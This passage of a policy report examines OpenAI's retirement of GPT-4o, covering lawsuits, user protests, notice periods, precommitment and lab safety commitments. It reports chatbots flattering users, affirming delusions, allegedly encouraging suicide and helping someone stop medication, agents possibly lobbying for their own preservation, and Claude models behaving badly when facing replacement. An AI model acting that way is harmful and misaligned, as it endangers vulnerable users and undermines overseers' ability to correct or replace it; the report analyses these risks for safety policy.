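At least one lawsuit links GPT-4o to a death in those six months. Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide at the start of November 2025. His mother, Stephanie Gray, alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations with him and encouraged him to take his life, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. OpenAI called the death a "very tragic situation" and said it was reviewing the filings. Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son's favorite book to encourage his suicide* notes that GPT-4o had stopped being the default in August but was still available to him.

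Even if the allegations are true, it is unclear how much difference restoring GPT-4o made. According to the complaint, Gordon became emotionally dependent on the chatbot in late 2024, long before GPT-5 was released. Without GPT-4o, he might have stopped using the chatbot or continued with a newer model that was safer in tests but still made serious mistakes. The conversation at the centre of the case took place in late October, after OpenAI had begun sending sensitive messages to other models. Either that system did not reroute his messages, or a newer model wrote some of the replies, and the chat records could show which.

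Plaintiffs have filed many more cases since. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI on a single day in October 2026, and that private plaintiffs brought five more that week. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that later that month, the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026, alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for her to stop her medication. No court had tested that claim when EconoTimes covered the case in *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

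These cases count as harm from the delay only if the person was using GPT-4o between August 2025 and February 2026 and a newer model would probably have done better. Even a low rate of harm could matter. If 400,000 people used the restored model, and each month it caused one extra crisis for every 100,000 of them, there would be 24 extra crises over six months. Nobody has measured the real rate, or how many people the extra time helped.

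### Ways to keep using a retired model

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users who could write some code, or find someone who could, were still able to use the model through the API. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some began building their own versions before the February deadline. *GPT4o*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes an app that kept recent conversation in a running buffer and stored older memories, chosen by the AI, in attached files. The user still wanted a fixed copy of the latest GPT-4o because the dated versions from 2024 behaved differently.

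An app of this kind runs on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI can end it by switching off the model. Until then, it may be riskier than ChatGPT. GPT-4o behaved worse through the API in Kirgis and colleagues' tests, and the app lacks ChatGPT's safety routing unless its maker builds something similar.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also describes users who were training replacements on their own computers with the original GPT-4o's help. A public model trained on GPT-4o's replies can pick up its phrasing and its habit of agreeing, though probably not all of its knowledge or judgement. OpenAI cannot switch such a copy off. Retiring GPT-4o could therefore leave a few people with a cruder version with the same faults and no safety team.

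Other users move a persona to a rival service. One commenter on Lopez's post reported recreating the same persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but said reasoning models tended to drop it. Whether moving reduces harm depends on where people go, as with other restricted products.

The demand with the most lasting consequences is for the model's weights. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition started on 1 February 2026, asked OpenAI to publish them under a non-commercial research licence, with "appropriate safety measures". It also asked for affordable access and a simple interface for people who can't code. It disputed OpenAI's figure of 0.1% daily use, arguing that free users had no access and that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5. A second petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, argued for release on behalf of neurodivergent users, some of whom relied on the model for emotional regulation.

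At one count, the *Save GPT-4o* petition had 463 of the more than 20,000 signatures on all the petitions about the model's retirement. But if OpenAI ever agreed to release the weights, it could not take them back. A licence would discourage companies from selling access, but it would not stop individuals from copying the weights, removing safeguards or offering the model to children. Few people own hardware that could run a model of GPT-4o's likely size, so most would depend on whoever was willing to host it.

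There are still good reasons to preserve the model. Researchers could study which of its traits helped people and which did harm, and test the campaign's claims about accessibility. OpenAI could keep the weights and give approved researchers access on its own machines, and it could end that access if something went wrong. In May 2026, the #Keep4o Community asked for a paid "Legacy Tier" with a daily limit on use. That would prolong GPT-4o's service, but OpenAI could also end it later.

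### What could make lock-in more likely

Personal agents could give many more people a reason to resist a change. Bernard and Hendrix note that OpenAI began rolling out Dots, its system of autonomous agents, around the start of October 2026. If an agent manages someone's email, accounts and plans, losing it would disrupt their daily life even if they felt no affection for it. An agent with access to email and social media could also send appeals as well as draft them, so any tendency to encourage its own defence would matter more. Naito expects attachment to grow even stronger if companies put such systems into robots.

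The effect depends on how companies build these agents. If an agent's memories and account connections are separate from the model, a lab can replace the model and keep them. If the agent works well only with one model, any safety change could disrupt what the user has built around the agent.

Letting users transfer their histories would help for a similar reason. Wu cites a 2016 paper by Engels, who argued that people who can't take their data with them can become locked into a platform and have a weaker bargaining position when the service changes. With a full copy of their conversations and memories, users could move to another model and would have less reason to fight for the old one. This wouldn't satisfy someone who believes their companion exists only in GPT-4o, and it could also help users move to a service with fewer safeguards.

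### Isn't this just consumer choice?

Calling users' attachment to a model "lock-in" can make an ordinary preference sound like a malfunction. People often campaign to save discontinued products without being considered a danger to society. Paying customers in Lai's sample described GPT-4o's removal as a violation of their right to choose the tools that structure their work. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, some supporters say that blaming the model for mental health problems is a new moral panic, like the one over violent video games.

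Customers' power over companies is also worth protecting. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) counts consumer choice and voting among the explicit ways people control large systems, and warns that AI could weaken these controls. A lab that learned to ignore its users would be harder to correct when it made a model worse, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

Choice is a weaker defence when the product itself damages a person's judgement. Altman proposed a reasonable test in the August 2025 statement that Kellogg reproduces. He wrote that heavy use is nothing to worry about if people get good advice, move towards their own goals and become more satisfied with their lives over several years. He considered it bad if they feel better after each chat while the chatbot nudges them away from their long-term wellbeing, or if they want to use it less and feel unable to. By that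 standard, some of GPT-4o's users were making a sensible choice and others were not, and we can't tell which from a petition signature.

A user's choice is also not enough to justify keeping an unsafe model in service when other people may be hurt. To Vima reports that at least one of the lawsuits grouped together in San Francisco involves a ChatGPT user who killed someone else.

The strength of the choice argument therefore depends on what the protesters are asking for. It supports a paid option for adults who know the risks and can leave. It gives much less support to keeping a risky model as the default, since most people never choose a default. It can't justify publishing the weights, because that would also give the model to people who hadn't agreed to any of those conditions.

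## How should a change be announced and phased in?

A lab that decides to remove a risky behaviour must also choose what to tell users and how quickly to act. Waiting gives people time to adjust but leaves them with a model the lab considers unsafe. Much of the advice on both choices comes from research on workplaces, office software and programmers, and doesn't always suit people who are attached to a chatbot.

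### Which reason to give

OpenAI has sometimes given a safety reason for a change. When it withdrew the sycophantic update of April 2025, it said that sycophancy could affect users' mental health and encourage them to rely on the chatbot too much. That October, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT respond better to people in distress.

OpenAI took a different approach to retiring GPT-4o. In its January 2026 notice, it told users that the model "deserves special context", but cited only low usage and better replacements. In internal meetings, though, officials said they preferred to move users to safer alternatives, according to the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. OpenAI may have had several reasons, so the notice was not necessarily false, but it left out one that users would have wanted to know.

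The stated reason also affects how users can argue back. People who hear that too few customers use a model can dispute the figure or offer to pay more, and GPT-4o's supporters did both. If OpenAI had said that the model too often confirmed delusions, those supporters would have had to argue about the real issue, though the argument might have been bitter. A safety reason also helps people the model has already misled. Someone who believes GPT-4o's praise for their new theory of physics would benefit from learning that the model praised ideas too readily.

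Giving a safety reason also has drawbacks. It may help people who are suing the company, and it can sound like an insult to users who already resent being called addicted or deluded. A lab can reduce the insult by describing the model's faults instead of its users' weaknesses. Altman did the opposite in August 2025, when he wrote that a "small percentage" of users could not tell reality from fiction or role-play, according to Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*. He wrote this only after users had protested, which made the concern easier to dismiss as an excuse. At launch, as Willison noted, the release notes had simply listed GPT-4o among several older models that OpenAI would retire.

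Companies also often change a chatbot without announcing it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that affects how a system behaves but that the provider does not publicly tie to a particular version and date. The paper scored nine AI companies on how well they document changes after release. The companies averaged 44% of the available points, with OpenAI at 62% and Meta at 22%. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for its developers while replacing the model behind it several times. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a question was the one in the company's safety reports. One person did the scoring, though a second author checked the evidence.

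An unannounced change can avoid a protest if nobody notices it, but users who are attached to a chatbot often notice. One wrote on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Emotional Harm Through AI*, that the chatbot's tone had become flat, "like a person is gone", without any explanation. When a lab doesn't announce one change, users also have a reason to suspect others, including changes that never happened.

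Wu's figures suggest that protesters cared more about explanations than timetables. Calls for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, a very broad category, were about four times as common as calls for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or an adequate replacement. Of the posts that made a demand, 12% called for a fairer transition and 21% called for OpenAI to stop or undo measures such as routing.

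### Jokes, insults and sympathy

OpenAI made the first removal worse with a joke. According to a summary of the GPT-5 launch reproduced in thezvi's *GPT-5s Are Alive*, GPT-4o wrote a eulogy "for our previous models" so that viewers could compare it with GPT-5's version. Wu describes it as GPT-4o's eulogy for itself. OpenAI was demonstrating that GPT-5 wrote better, and any other writing task would have worked as well. To someone about to lose a companion, the eulogy could easily look like mockery.

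The employee did similar damage in November 2025 when he wrote that he hoped GPT-4o "dies soon". According to Wu, the eulogy and staff remarks like this became part of the dispute over OpenAI's attitude to its users. A lab can't control everything its employees post, but it can ask them not to ridicule customers who are losing a model.

OpenAI was more careful in 2026. It admitted that losing GPT-4o would "feel frustrating for some users" and published a help page, *What to expect when models change*, for people who found the change difficult. The page acknowledges that a model may have helped someone through "stressful moments" and directs readers to crisis support. It mentions safety only as one of the general aims of updating models.

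The date undid some of this effort. To Vima reports that many users felt losing GPT-4o the day before Valentine's Day was a cruel joke. OpenAI could easily have moved the date by a week, and this kind of sympathy is worth offering even if it doesn't reduce complaints.

### Do explanations make people accept a restriction?

In a 1994 experiment, the psychologist Jerald Greenberg studied 732 clerical workers whose employer was banning smoking at work. He varied how thoroughly the announcement explained the need for the ban and how much concern it expressed for the people affected. Heavy smokers accepted the ban least, but a thorough and considerate announcement raised their acceptance more than other workers'.

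This is encouraging for labs, because heavy smokers, like attached users, have the most to lose. But the workers answered immediately after the announcement, so their answers can't show whether they still accepted the ban months later. And they already knew smoking was dangerous, whereas many of GPT-4o's supporters believed the model was good for them.

Giving people a say may also help. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students worked towards a target that the experimenter set. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the process fairest. Even those who spoke when it was too late to matter thought it fairer than those who had no say did.

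A lab shouldn't consult users on a decision it has already made. If it has decided that a model is too dangerous to keep, it can say so and ask users about the date, the replacement and what they want to save. Asking whether to retire the model would mostly draw answers from people who want to keep it, and ignoring those answers would make them angrier.

Apologies are more awkward, because people usually take an apology as a promise to behave differently. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, explanatory and empathetic apologies from chatbots for their own mistakes, such as false statements. This differs from a company apologising for a restriction it intends to keep. The company can sincerely apologise for poor notice or a faulty filter, and it can fix both without removing the restriction.

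A lab could run its own test by giving random groups of users different announcements of the same change, then comparing complaints, cancellations and survey answers. Users would soon compare the announcements on Reddit, so the test would have to be quick. It would also be wrong to withhold a serious warning from one group, so the lab could give everyone the same facts and vary only the level of detail and the tone.

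### What Google learned from redesigning its products

Google researchers studied a milder form of this problem, which they called "change aversion," the discomfort people feel when something unfamiliar replaces something familiar. *Minimizing Change Aversion for the Google Drive Launch* (Sedley and Müller, 2013) describes how the company tried to reduce this discomfort when Google Drive began to replace an older list of documents in 2012. It recommends ten steps, including warning users, explaining the benefits, letting people switch between the old and new designs, and telling them what has improved in response to complaints.

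Google surveyed random samples of users throughout the launch. Sedley and Müller reported that reactions were significantly more positive than in earlier redesigns without these steps, but gave no figures. Google also used all ten steps at once, and the product itself may have been better than the others. Sedley and Müller called for controlled experiments to find out which steps worked. *Minimizing change aversion through mixed methods research*, a later case study by Pettersson, Fredriksson and colleagues (2023), also covered a single product, a Spotify redesign.

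In *Google's Take on "Change Aversion" Misses the Point*, the designer Jared Spool (2012) objected to the idea of change aversion. He argued that people love change, and gave the example of a teenager getting her first phone. Sedley and Müller replied, in effect, that a first phone takes nothing away. That is a fair answer, but Spool's objection is a useful warning to companies that would rather blame their customers' psychology than a bad product.

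In *Change aversion*, Sedley suggested a way to tell whether users dislike a change only because they need time to adjust or because it has made the product worse for them. Their satisfaction should fall and then recover in the first case, but will settle at a lower level in the second. Sedley also described showing a new design to 1% of users first and comparing them with a control group.

A lasting fall in satisfaction after a safety change does not necessarily mean that the lab made a mistake. Users who enjoyed constant agreement may never like a less agreeable chatbot as much. To judge the change, the lab would also have to measure whether people, including those who had left, were better off.

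### Ways of phasing in a change

The table compares the main methods. Only advance notice has a large study of AI models behind it, and that study followed developers.

| Method | What it buys | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Time to adapt | Longer exposure to the old behaviour, and time to organise a protest | Observational study of developers |
| Opt-in period | Control over when to switch | People who like the risky behaviour switch last | Research on other software |
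| Temporary legacy access | Relief for people who can't switch yet | Longest exposure for the most attached users | Cases without a comparison group |
| Tone controls | Some of the old warmth | Possibly more sycophancy | Tests of warmth, which did not measure protest |
| Transferable history | Less lost work and context | Old conversations may bring harmful patterns with them | Plausible |
| Farewell period | A chance to say goodbye | More emotional use of a risky model | Users' accounts |
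| One group first | Early protection for that group | Everyone else waits, and some people end up in the wrong group | Plausible |

### How much notice is enough?

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined what developers did when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models from their APIs. Kim searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for changes that replaced a retired model, and matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement. He estimated that developers made 82% of these changes after the old model had shut down. Some of these late changes only tidied up unused code, but about 40% of the rest repaired something that had broken.

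When companies gave longer notice, a smaller share of replacements came late, meaning after the shutdown. The share was 89% when Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice and 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a tool for building chatbots. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late replacement by about 60%. For example, if 90% of developers were late with 60 days' notice, about 78% would be late with 120 days.

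The relationship was less consistent than those figures suggest. For four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice, the late share ranged from 59% to 97%, so six months was sometimes no better than two. The best result came from a single product. Developers had to rewrite their code to leave it, which may have made them plan ahead. Across the 13 retirements Kim compared, the link between notice and lateness was so weak that it could have been due to chance.

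A firm shutdown date may also matter. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and developers kept replacing it at a rate of 23 to 29 changes a week, with no rush around either date. After three of Anthropic's retirements, which had firm dates, weekly replacements jumped to 25 times their earlier level. This suggests that software had broken, so a firm date does not help much if people miss the warning. Kim recommends putting warnings in the API's replies, where a running program can detect them, as well as in emails.

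Only 8% of the developers who named a replacement had moved to another company, so a provider would probably lose few customers by giving longer notice. But we can infer little from this about ChatGPT users who are attached to a model. OpenAI switches them to a new model automatically, so they have no code to repair, and planning ahead can't replace what they lose. Notice still gives them time to save conversations, finish a project or find other support.

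Notice also gives users time to campaign, as GPT-4o's users did in February 2026, and it does not prevent grief. In 2025 Anthropic gave two months' notice before shutting off three Claude 3 models, and Platformer reports that some users held a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet in San Francisco that included a "resurrection ritual". Still, a funeral is easier for a company to accept than a demand to restore the model, and it may help the people attending more.

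The right notice period depends on how dangerous the model is. If a model caused 24 extra crises in six months, as in the earlier example, each extra week of notice would lead to about one more crisis. A lab might reasonably accept that for two weeks to let people prepare, but not for six months. If the model had started encouraging suicide rather than flattering people too much, even two weeks would be too long, and the lab should remove it first and explain immediately afterwards.

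### Opting in and keeping the old model

An opt-in period lets users try the new model before they have to switch. Lai, summarising earlier research on software, writes that opt-in changes with clear settings help people adapt by letting them keep a sense of control. This should make reactance less likely. An opt-in period might also have exposed GPT-5's faults before everyone depended on it.

If a safety change is opt-in, the people who most need the new model may be the last to choose it. Someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed their special destiny is unlikely to opt in to a model that disagrees, so early users are a poor guide to how everyone will react. Opt-in works well for changes in style or features, but a lab that wants to stop dangerous behaviour should use it only briefly, or keep the most serious protections on in both the old and new versions.

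Legacy access has the same problem, and it lasts longer. It helps a writer in the middle of a book, but it also keeps the most devoted users on the old model. OpenAI made this worse by announcing GPT-4o's end date only 15 days ahead. While Altman was saying he had no plans to retire it, users had little reason to prepare. A lab could instead set an end date when it first offers legacy access, announce it then, and keep the old model closed to new users.

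A lab can also end access in stages, as OpenAI did when it let organisations keep GPT-4o in Custom GPTs for seven weeks longer than everyone else. Giving organisations more time makes sense for safety if, as seems likely, fewer people use a workplace tool as a companion. A lab can also gradually reduce how long each person may use the old model, as Character.AI did with teenagers' chat time. If the daily limit were halved every week, people would have less than half as much time with the model over four weeks as they would with full access. Heavy users would lose the most time, and they may be at greatest risk.

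### Keeping something of the old model

Tone controls let a lab offer warmth without keeping the old model, but they can't recreate that model's character. An OpenAI developer said GPT-4o's character can't be reproduced, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. A lab that advertises a "friendly" setting as a substitute will disappoint some people. Any setting that makes a model warmer also risks making it less accurate.

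Users can keep their history more easily. According to OpenAI's help page, newer models can draw on what users shared about their interests and goals in old conversations. Lai suggests going further, with archives and ways to carry parts of a relationship from one model to another. These would help people whose work depends on months of context.

But the old conversations may contain the very behaviour the lab wants to remove. In Moore and colleagues' tests, models became less likely to discourage self-harm when given hundreds of earlier messages. A new model given months of GPT-4o's romantic or delusional replies may continue in the same style. A lab could let users download and read everything but pass only selected facts, such as their job and writing preferences, to the new model. It would then have to explain to users why it withheld the rest from the model.

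A farewell period is meant for people who care about ending the relationship well. One user Lai quotes wrote of their companion, Hugh, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Giving people a few days seems kind, and users of the Soulmate app spent theirs saving their companions. But a last conversation could be dangerous for someone in crisis, especially if the chatbot begs them not to leave or talks about dying together. Labs should test how a model responds to goodbyes before inviting millions of people to say them. A permanent, readable archive is safer because people can return to it without getting new replies.

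### Starting with teenagers

A lab can also apply stricter rules to one group before deciding whether everyone needs them. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which automatically gives under-18s stronger protections. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives safety as a reason and says the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

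ChatGPT should not call itself a friend, said Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, in comments quoted in *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026). Teenagers get more frequent reminders to take breaks, and they or their parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. OpenAI expected to finish most of the rollout within two weeks.

OpenAI introduced these limits together with quizzes, study tools and new colours and voices. The colours and voices let teenagers personalise the app without making the chatbot seem more human. These additions may make the restrictions easier to accept, although they may not satisfy teenagers who wanted a confidant.

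Starting with minors is easier for a company to defend, since many people who oppose limits on adults accept them for children. It also protects a vulnerable group without waiting for agreement about adults. Because the rules depend on an age setting, OpenAI can tighten them for minors without taking a model away from adults.

The main practical difficulty is working out who is a minor. OpenAI places people in the teen version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. When OpenAI first described the plan, it said it would treat users as minors if it could not determine their age, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is rolling out age-appropriate features for teens*. Misclassified adults can verify their age and ask OpenAI to remove the protections, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts*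 (2026). It is reasonable to ask this of adults to protect children if mistakes are rare, but some will resent having to prove their age to get back a service they already had.

Mistaking a teenager for an adult is harder to fix than the reverse, because the teenager has little reason to report it. OpenAI admits that its automated systems can make mistakes, and it can't guarantee that every reply to a teenager will be suitable, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

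The limits on romantic and friend-like replies won't help vulnerable adults until OpenAI extends them beyond teenagers. The teenage rollout could still give the company some idea of what to expect from a wider change, for example if teenagers who lose these replies sleep better or move to another chatbot. But teenagers differ from adults, and OpenAI changed teenagers' study tools at the same time, so it would have to test the relational limits separately.

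## Which commitments make a lab less likely to reverse a change?

A lab can announce a change carefully and still reverse it when users protest. It can make this less likely through precommitment, which means taking a step in advance that makes reversal difficult or impossible. Most commitments AI labs have made so far are easy to undo, and few cover how a chatbot talks to people.

### Why good plans fall apart

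Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that a government's best plan today may be one it won't want to follow later, even if nothing unexpected happens. Economists call this time inconsistency. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of a government that wants nobody to build on a floodplain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood relief. Builders ignore the announcement because they expect the government to want to help once families live there and the river rises. If the government bans building on the floodplain instead, no families will live there to need relief.

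Kydland and Prescott argued in 1977 that binding rules can help because people act on what they expect a policymaker to do later, and a free hand changes what they expect. Before then, rules seemed to add nothing because, as Fischer (1988) explains, a policymaker with a free hand could always choose whatever a rule would have required. The committee for the Nobel Prize (2004) in economics, which the two men won, noted that many policy decisions have the problem Kydland and Prescott described. It doesn't require a bad government, and Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it can arise even in a society of identical households.

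Before a lab retires a model, it wants users to believe that it will stand firm. But once thousands are cancelling their subscriptions, the lab may be better off giving way, and users who expect this have a good reason to protest. This can happen even at a lab that sincerely wants to keep the change.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety change is worth 10 to a lab, counting lower legal risk and its own concern for users. Users protest, and outlasting them would do 12 in damage through cancellations and bad press. The lab would end up at −2 if it kept the change and at 0 if it gave up the benefit and reversed it, so it reverses the change.

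Now suppose the lab had arranged in advance to face a penalty of 5 for reversing the change. Reversing it would then lose the lab 15 (10 in benefit plus the penalty), while keeping it would still lose 12, so the lab would keep the change. If users foresee this, many may stop protesting early, and the lab would then lose only 3.

| Situation | Result if the lab holds | Result if it concedes | What it does |
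|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0 | Concedes |
| Penalty of 5, full protest | 10 − 12 = −2 | −5 | Holds |
| Penalty of 5, users stop early | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 | Holds |

A lab may still hesitate to bind itself. If the penalty doesn't get users to stop early, the lab keeps the safety change but ends up at −2, worse than the 0 it would get by staying free to concede. With these numbers, the lab gains from the penalty only if the chance that users stop early is above two in nine, or about 22%. The people the change protects benefit either way, which is one reason for someone other than the lab to impose the penalty.

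Users won't stop early if they doubt the penalty. They are right to doubt it if the lab can cancel the penalty, because the lab would then again lose 10 by conceding, and it would give way. If the penalty is real but users don't believe in it, the lab keeps the change and loses the full 12.

The plan can also fail if people protest out of grief or, like many of GPT-4o's supporters, because they want the company to answer for its decision. They may carry on even if they are sure to lose. If holding firm now did 16 points of damage to the lab because of their protest, the lab would end up at −6 by holding firm and −5 by conceding. It would therefore concede, giving up the safety change and incurring the penalty.

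### A reputation for holding firm

A lab that expects more disputes has another reason to keep a change, because users of its other models are watching. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten studied this kind of situation by imagining a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a shop, and the chain decides whether to start a price war that would hurt them both. The chain won't fight in the last town, because no rivals are left to deter. Since everyone knows this, fighting in the nineteenth town can't deter the last rival, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. Selten accepted the logic but called it a paradox, because fighting the first few rivals to frighten off the rest seems sensible, and he doubted that a real chain would behave as the logic predicts.

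David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a solution in 1982. If rivals think there is a small chance that the chain's owner always fights, even an ordinary owner has a reason to fight early on, because giving in once would show that he is ordinary and encourage every later rival to enter. The owner would stop bluffing only near the end, when few rivals were left to deter.

By the same reasoning, a lab may do better to hold even when conceding would leave it better off in the current dispute. In the first row of the table, the lab gains 2 by conceding. But suppose it plans four similar changes, and conceding now raises the chance of a full protest against each one from 20% to 60%. Each protest leaves the lab at least 10 worse off, whether it holds or gives way. The expected extra loss is at least 4 × 0.4 × 10 = 16, which is more than the gain of 2, so the lab should hold.

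A reputation for keeping to announced changes can discourage protest only among users who know the company's record, and someone losing a favourite model for the first time may not know it. OpenAI's concessions over GPT-4o and Standard Voice in 2025 may have encouraged the protesters of 2026. From February 2026 the company kept to its announced retirement dates for ChatGPT's models, but users were still protesting in November over GPT-5.6 and the voice modes.

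### What labs have committed to

The main commitments differ in who controls them and what they cover.

| Commitment | Who can change it | What reversal costs the lab | Does it cover a chatbot's manner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement schedule | The lab | Complaints, mostly from developers | Only by ending a whole model |
| Published behaviour rules | The lab | Public criticism and perhaps retraining | Yes |
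| Safety framework | The lab, sometimes with its board's approval | Public criticism, and penalties where a law applies | Very little |
| Outside auditor under the White House accord | The lab, which hires the auditor | Bad publicity and friction with the government | Not explicitly |
| Joint action by labs | Any lab that pulls out | Criticism from rivals and the public | It could, within competition law |

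A retirement schedule could help by setting a model's end date before users become attached to it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists an earliest retirement date for each active model in its API, usually a year after release. Claude Fable 5.2 will stay available until at least 9 November 2027. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest date on 15 October 2026 but was still active in early December. The schedule therefore stops Anthropic from retiring a model too soon, but still allows it to keep a popular one for years. Altman's promises about GPT-4o, which concerned notice and continued access, also set no latest date. To precommit to a retirement, a lab would have to publish one.

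Anthropic can also change the schedule's terms by editing a web page, and it has made small changes this way. Around late 2024, it labeled the column of dates "Guaranteed Available Until", but it now calls them tentative retirement dates. In early November 2026, it still promised that affected customers would "always be notified by email". A month later, it was telling customers on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves.

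Published behaviour rules are the commitments that come closest to covering a chatbot's manner. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, both include rules against sycophancy. OpenAI publishes dated versions of the Spec, so outsiders can see when it weakens a rule. But a rule does little unless the lab tests whether its models follow it. The Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update of April 2025 without testing for it. The Spec also didn't require OpenAI to keep a retired model out of service, so the company could restore GPT-4o that August without changing the Spec.

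In a safety framework, a lab sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concentrate on abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems. OpenAI's framework once covered persuasion too, the category closest to a chatbot's influence on its users, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025, the same month as the sycophantic update. It planned to deal with persuasion through the Model Spec and other policies. The revised framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so competition could weaken the commitment.

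### Auditors and joint action

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

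Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The auditors will check whether each company's own controls work. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's text, which lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. The text doesn't mention flattery or emotional reliance, so a lab could probably restore a sycophantic model and still pass its audit. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), an earlier set of voluntary promises, had a similar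 limit. Its commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any yet released, so they suit a new, more capable model better than a change of personality in an old one.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to audit a lab, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A lab could hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the audit missed the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so she stands to gain from stricter rules, but her examples are realistic.

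Before restoring any model, a lab could also ask its auditor to measure how often the model endorses delusions and publish the result. The lab could still restore the model, but it would have to defend a bad result in public.

If labs made a change together, unhappy users would have fewer places to go, so each lab would lose less by keeping it. Suppose that 8 of the 12 in the worked example came from customers who left for rivals. If every rival made the same change, the lab would lose only 4 by keeping it, and would keep it even without a penalty for reversing.

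US competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, even if they are well intentioned. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the society's ban on competitive bidding, which it had defended as a way to protect public safety. Labs would take less legal risk if they shared evidence and tests and let each company decide what to do than if they agreed to withdraw romantic companions on the same day. The accord avoids this problem by stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

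Legal caution about a pact between the labs also protects users. A pact would weaken users' power to leave, including when the labs were wrong. It might also push some users towards small apps and public models outside the pact.

### Keeping the old weights

Anthropic made model retirement less final in November 2025. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use and to record the answers. Its reasons included users' fondness for particular models, the value of old models to researchers, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and tests in which some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement.

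Storing a retired model's weights may lower the stakes for users, since the model could return one day. But it also leaves the lab able to reverse the retirement, which is the opposite of precommitment. Deleting the weights would be the firmest commitment available, because the lab could not restore the model however much users protested. It would also be a poor commitment, because it would destroy research material and make a mistaken retirement permanent.

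Anthropic promised to preserve model weights. It did not promise to keep old models available to users, because its costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it runs. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi called the promises "excellent first steps" that went further than anything he had seen from other labs, but he also wanted practical ways to preserve access.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of the Claude app, and to developers on request. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter after it expressed a wish in its interview to keep sharing its "musings". The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* was sceptical of this treatment. Treating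 a retired model like a retired colleague may make users more attached to the next one.

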